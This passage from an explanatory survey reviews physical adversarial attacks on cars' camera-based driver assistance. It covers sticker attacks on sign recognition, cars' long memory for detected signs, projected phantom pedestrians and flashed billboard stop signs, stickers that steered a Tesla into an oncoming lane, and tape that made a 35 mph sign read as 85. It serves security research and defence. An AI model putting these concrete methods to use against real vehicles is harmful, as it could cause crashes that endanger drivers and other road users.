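The cars were 2023 and 2024 models. The researchers tested four but listed five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), because they had agreed with the companies not to reveal which manufacturer's car gave which result. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both.

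Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE because they were the only sticker attacks that had hidden a real sign from networks other than the one used to compute them. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the attacks' developers. In the original test setups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did better (84.5% compared with 60.5%). The team computed each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN. They had 30 combinations to test, from three attacks, two networks and five sign functions across the four cars.

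The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, and repeated each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign meant before the car passed it. The cars showed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign, so the researchers checked the display at that point.

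The table gives the number of successful runs out of three. The last column gives the transfer rate between research networks that the original paper reported. All the cars displayed unaltered signs every time.

| Attack and network used | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit | Published transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
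| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |

Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The published transfer rates average 51.6% and predicted the results on these cars poorly. FTE had by far the highest published rate and had fooled a production car in its developers' own test, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest published rate but produced one of the two successes.

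The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% partly reflects a stricter test. The original papers mostly counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues judged each approach to the sign as a whole. An attack that hides a sign in half of all frames scores 50% on the first measure but may score zero on the second.

Three runs are also too few to establish a rate of 0% or 100%. An attack that worked half the time would fail three times in a row in one out of eight tests, so the 28 failures could include a few attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues argue that further runs would probably not change the results, because each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. They also stopped at three because testing one car took over two hours, and 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

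Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why Car 2's stop-sign function was so easy to fool. Wang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have adjusted it to reduce false alarms, or that it uses an older network. The first explanation is plausible because settings that avoid false stop signs also make real ones easier to hide. Car 2 recognized every altered speed limit sign correctly, so a weakness in one function doesn't imply a weakness in the whole camera system.

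Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that every model of a brand uses the same system. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, excluding it would lower the share to about 19%.

### A sign remembered for a minute

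While investigating why so many attacks failed, the researchers found that three of the four cars store a detected sign for much longer than ordinary tracking software would. They parked a car, showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds, then hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it had been visible for only one second and a minute had passed since. Car 2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot where the sign had been. When the researchers used a speed limit sign, Cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the limit as they drove past the spot, although the sign was gone. Car 1 dropped the stop sign from memory within 20 seconds every time.

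Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car discards the sign after passing its location rather than after a fixed time. The tracking thresholds discussed earlier keep an object for at most about two seconds after the last detection. The longest delay tested was one minute, so the cars may retain signs for longer.

The design makes sense for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a speed limit sign just before the car reaches it, and the limit still applies. But the design also means a car may keep a false sign that it detected for only a moment.

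### Why hiding needs every interval and inventing needs one

Suppose the approach to a sign consists of *m* intervals, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. If the car detects a real sign in any of them, it will display the sign at the right moment. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed in all *m* intervals, while an appearing attack has to succeed in only one, because the car then stores the false sign.

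If an attack succeeds in each interval with probability *x*, and the intervals are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

hiding = xᵐ

appearing = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The second formula subtracts the chance that the attack fails in every interval. The table gives the results for five intervals.

| Success in each interval | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
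| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

Success rates usually vary with distance, so Wang and colleagues also give a general version. They divide the detection distance *d* into *n* equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate *fᵢ* in each:

hiding = Π fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

appearing = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

Here *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the minimum time it needs to store a sign. The exponent is the number of these intervals that fit into one stretch. At 25 mph, a car that needs half a second to store a sign travels 5.6 metres in that time, so a 5-metre stretch contains about 0.9 intervals.

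They also prove that hiding an object can't be easier than inventing one if both have the same success rate in every interval. Hiding has to succeed in all the intervals, and an attack that does so has also succeeded in at least one, which is all that inventing requires.

To apply the formulas, the researchers printed stop signs with each attack and measured outdoors how often research networks missed them at distances from 30 metres down to zero. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storing times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign with its estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach.

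| Attack | Frames, network known to attacker | Whole approach | Frames, six other networks | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over a single range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. This also explains why RP2 and FTE seem, in the table, to do better against unfamiliar networks than against the one they were designed for. The figures for the six unfamiliar networks are averages, and an attack that happens to work at all distances on one or two of them can raise the average above the result for a single network on which it is weak over one range.

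On the network known to the attacker, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack. But the formulas give the appearing attack a higher estimated success rate over a whole approach, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. On the six other networks, the estimates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

Memory also makes some improvements to appearing attacks of little use. Zhao and colleagues nested two patterns in one poster so that it would work from both near and far. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the share of frames in which the attack succeeded rose from below 70% to above 80%, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

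By the same reasoning, a defence has to restore the sign in only one interval to stop a hiding attack, but has to suppress the false sign in every interval to stop an appearing attack.

### How much the memory explains

The calculated success rates, 3.1% for hiding an object and 96.9% for inventing one, assume that the intervals are independent. They probably aren't, because misses tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, the attack would work in every interval on half of all days and in none on the others, so hiding and inventing would each succeed 50% of the time. Inventing would still be at least as easy as hiding, but its advantage could be anywhere between zero and the calculated gap.

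The formula for hiding also counts detections that come too late for the car to stop. In the earlier simulations, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, so hiding the sign until the car was 15 metres away would make the car run it. If each 5-metre stretch is one interval, SIB has a 39% chance of hiding the sign all the way from 30 metres, but a 99% chance of hiding it from 30 metres down to 15. These measurements may not be typical, because the same detector, YOLO v3, rarely missed a SIB sign between 15 and 20 metres in the simulation study.

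The low speed of the road test made the sign harder to hide. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. An attack that hides a sign in 90% of one-second intervals has a 24% chance of hiding it for the whole distance at 5 mph and a 75% chance at 25 mph. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed. The two attacks that fooled Car 2 must have hidden the sign almost continuously, since an attack with a 24% chance of success per run would have only about a 1 in 70 chance of succeeding in all three runs.

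Memory alone also doesn't explain the results. Car 1 had no long memory for stop signs, which should have made it the easiest to fool, but it resisted all six attacks. Car 2 had that memory, yet its stop-sign function was the only one that failed. Differences between the cars' detectors must explain at least these results, and perhaps most of the others.

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so that half of their argument relies on calculation, but a later experiment supports it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that made production cars display signs that weren't there. The researchers drove each car past the pattern ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either in front of the car or to one side. After every run, they moved the car away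 and made sure its memory was clear.

The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall. This is far above the 6.67% for hiding, as expected from the memory argument. But the two experiments used different attacks and may have used different cars, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to memory. A fairer test would run a hiding attack and an appearing attack with similar success per frame on the same car. A false sign on the display is also unlikely to cause a wrong manoeuvre unless the car's cruise control uses it.

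### Projected pedestrians and flashed stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) react to pictures made only of light, which they called phantoms. They tested two generations of Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X, and the Mobileye 630, a camera device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. The phantoms were ordinary pictures of people and signs, not patterns computed to fool a neural network, so the attack required no knowledge of the software.

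In one test, researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road at night. A Tesla approaching with cruise control set to 18 mph detected the figure and slowed to 14 mph. In another, they inserted a stop sign for a fraction of a second into an advertisement on a television screen, which stood in for a digital billboard. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Projected road signs also caused a Mobileye device to issue false notifications.

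According to *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a report in Wired, a sign had to appear for 420 milliseconds to fool the Tesla reliably, while 125 milliseconds was enough for the Mobileye device. The researchers' website also gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla billboard test, but they later reported 500. The longer time seems more likely because it agrees with their measurements of how long the Tesla needed.

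A driver could easily miss a sign that appears for half a second in the corner of an advertisement. Daylight weakens projections, but Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that the attack on the Mobileye device, which worked best in late afternoon or at night, was still reasonably likely to succeed in fairly bright conditions.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a pedestrian where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla chose a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle even if only the camera detects it. Nassi told Wired that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored everything its other sensors hadn't confirmed.

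Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, replied in the same report that such pictures would not fool lidar and that the attack wouldn't work on most truly autonomous cars. The researchers had not tested a car with lidar. His objection is convincing for the projected pedestrian, since lidar would measure flat road. It is weaker for the billboard, because lidar can't reliably read a sign. Lidar could, however, show that the sign is part of a much larger screen.

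Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who have their hands on the wheel and can take over at any time. Mirsky objected that people don't use it that way. Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica that they didn't regard the demonstration as "spoofing". In these replies, neither company disputed that the systems reacted to the pictures.

As a defence, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, which needs only the camera image. Four small networks check an object's light, context, surface and depth, and a further step combines their outputs. A stop sign floating in a fast-food advertisement, for example, would have the wrong surroundings even if its shape were right. They report a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives (real objects rejected as fake), and they also tested the networks against adversarial attacks. The software could still reject a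 real sign over millions of kilometres of driving, because the false positive rate was measured only on test images.

### Small stickers that made a new lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is one of the few studies to compare making a production car miss real lane markings with making the same car see false ones. The researchers had broken into the computer of a Tesla running 2018 software, so they could give its lane-detection network edited pictures and read the output, although they treated the network itself as a black box.

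Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make a lane line disappear. Strong noise on the line worked in edited pictures, but weaker noise hardly changed the output. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest version. They concluded that the network was good at recognising damaged or partly covered lines, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many of them.

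A network that detects lanes from broken lines may also detect lanes that aren't there. When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a false lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and followed them into the oncoming lane. The researchers describe only one junction and give no success rate, so the test shows that the error is possible but doesn't establish how often it would happen.

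The difference between erasing a line and inventing one comes from how readily the network detects a line from weak evidence, not from memory.

The researchers also made the car detect rain on a dry day. Tesla's automatic wipers used a neural network that gave each camera picture a score between 0 and 1 for moisture on the windscreen. Testing a picture on the car took at least a second, which was too slow for attacks that estimate gradients from thousands of queries, so the researchers used a particle swarm instead. They started with 50 random noise patterns, scored each one on the car, and moved every pattern towards its own best earlier version and the best version found by any of them. One picture's score rose from 0.01 to 0.82 with a change that people could hardly see, and the wipers started.

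That attack edited the picture inside the car's computer. For a physical version, the team displayed patterns on a television in front of the car and used the car's output to guide the search for an effective one. Fine black and white dots had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them. A coarser pattern that resembled water or stone turned the wipers on.

Tesla dismissed both findings. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the company said that a television directly in front of the windscreen was not a real-world situation and that drivers could set the wipers by hand. It said the lane attack was not a real-world concern either, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. The reply about the wipers is reasonable, since unnecessary wiping does little harm, but overriding Autopilot works only if the driver reacts in time.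 In the 2.5-second reaction time that Sato and colleagues used, a car at 30 km/h travels 21 metres and may cross a small junction.

### Two inches of tape on a speed limit sign

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack that made a car misread a real sign. Researchers at the security company first computed sticker designs that fooled their own sign classifier. They then put the stickers on a 35 mph sign and tested it on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip.

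The cars misread the sign almost immediately, so the researchers kept removing stickers to find out how few they needed. A strip of black electrical tape about two inches (5 cm) long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the camera read the sign as 85. Misleading the older camera did not require a computed pattern, whereas misleading McAfee's own classifier had taken four stickers in particular places.

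The error could make the car speed up because one version of Tesla's cruise control could set its speed to the detected limit when the driver tapped the lever twice. In McAfee's demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee doesn't report this.

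Mobileye argued that a person could also misread the altered sign as 85, and that it had designed the camera to assist human drivers. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the company added that autonomous cars would also use other data, such as crowdsourced maps. A map that listed the road's limit as 35 would have contradicted the camera. A person who misread the 3 would probably find a limit of 85 implausible on most roads where 35 is normal.

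MIT Technology Review reports that Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. The researchers tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest version, which did not misread the sign, though they call this test very limited. Their results therefore apply to cars that were already four years old at the time, not to current ones.

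If a car has a memory like the one in the four cars, the outcome of such an attack would depend on which reading the car keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed limit sign only has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

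### Malicious use, false braking and regulation

Researchers caused all of these errors, and none of their reports describes an attack on a stranger's car. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time". In 2019, Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the lab's report. Tesla's statement covers only the attacks in that report and the years before 2019.

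A malicious attack might also be hard to recognise. An investigator who found tape on a speed limit sign could take it for vandalism, and a projected pedestrian leaves no physical trace. Unless the car had saved its camera images, a driver whose car braked for a phantom could only report that it had slowed for no apparent reason. Many drivers report this when there has been no attack.

Those ordinary complaints give some idea of how dangerous a false positive is. The US road-safety regulator's inquiry into Teslas, described earlier, found little demonstrated hazard, although drivers had complained of suddenly losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian lost only 4 mph, but it was travelling much more slowly to begin with.

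The regulator's conclusion doesn't apply to every attack. None of those drivers had reported a complete stop, whereas the stop sign in the advertisement made the car stop in the road. An attacker can choose a place where braking is especially dangerous, such as just beyond a bend, and can repeat the attack on one car after another. Errors that occur without an attack are spread over many roads and mostly happen where the following driver has room to react.

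UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries but not in the United States, requires manufacturers to assess and manage the cybersecurity risks of each vehicle type before it can be approved. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, but the example it gives is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The regulation prescribes no test with altered signs, road stickers or projected images, so manufacturers and approval authorities must decide how thoroughly to check a camera against such attacks.
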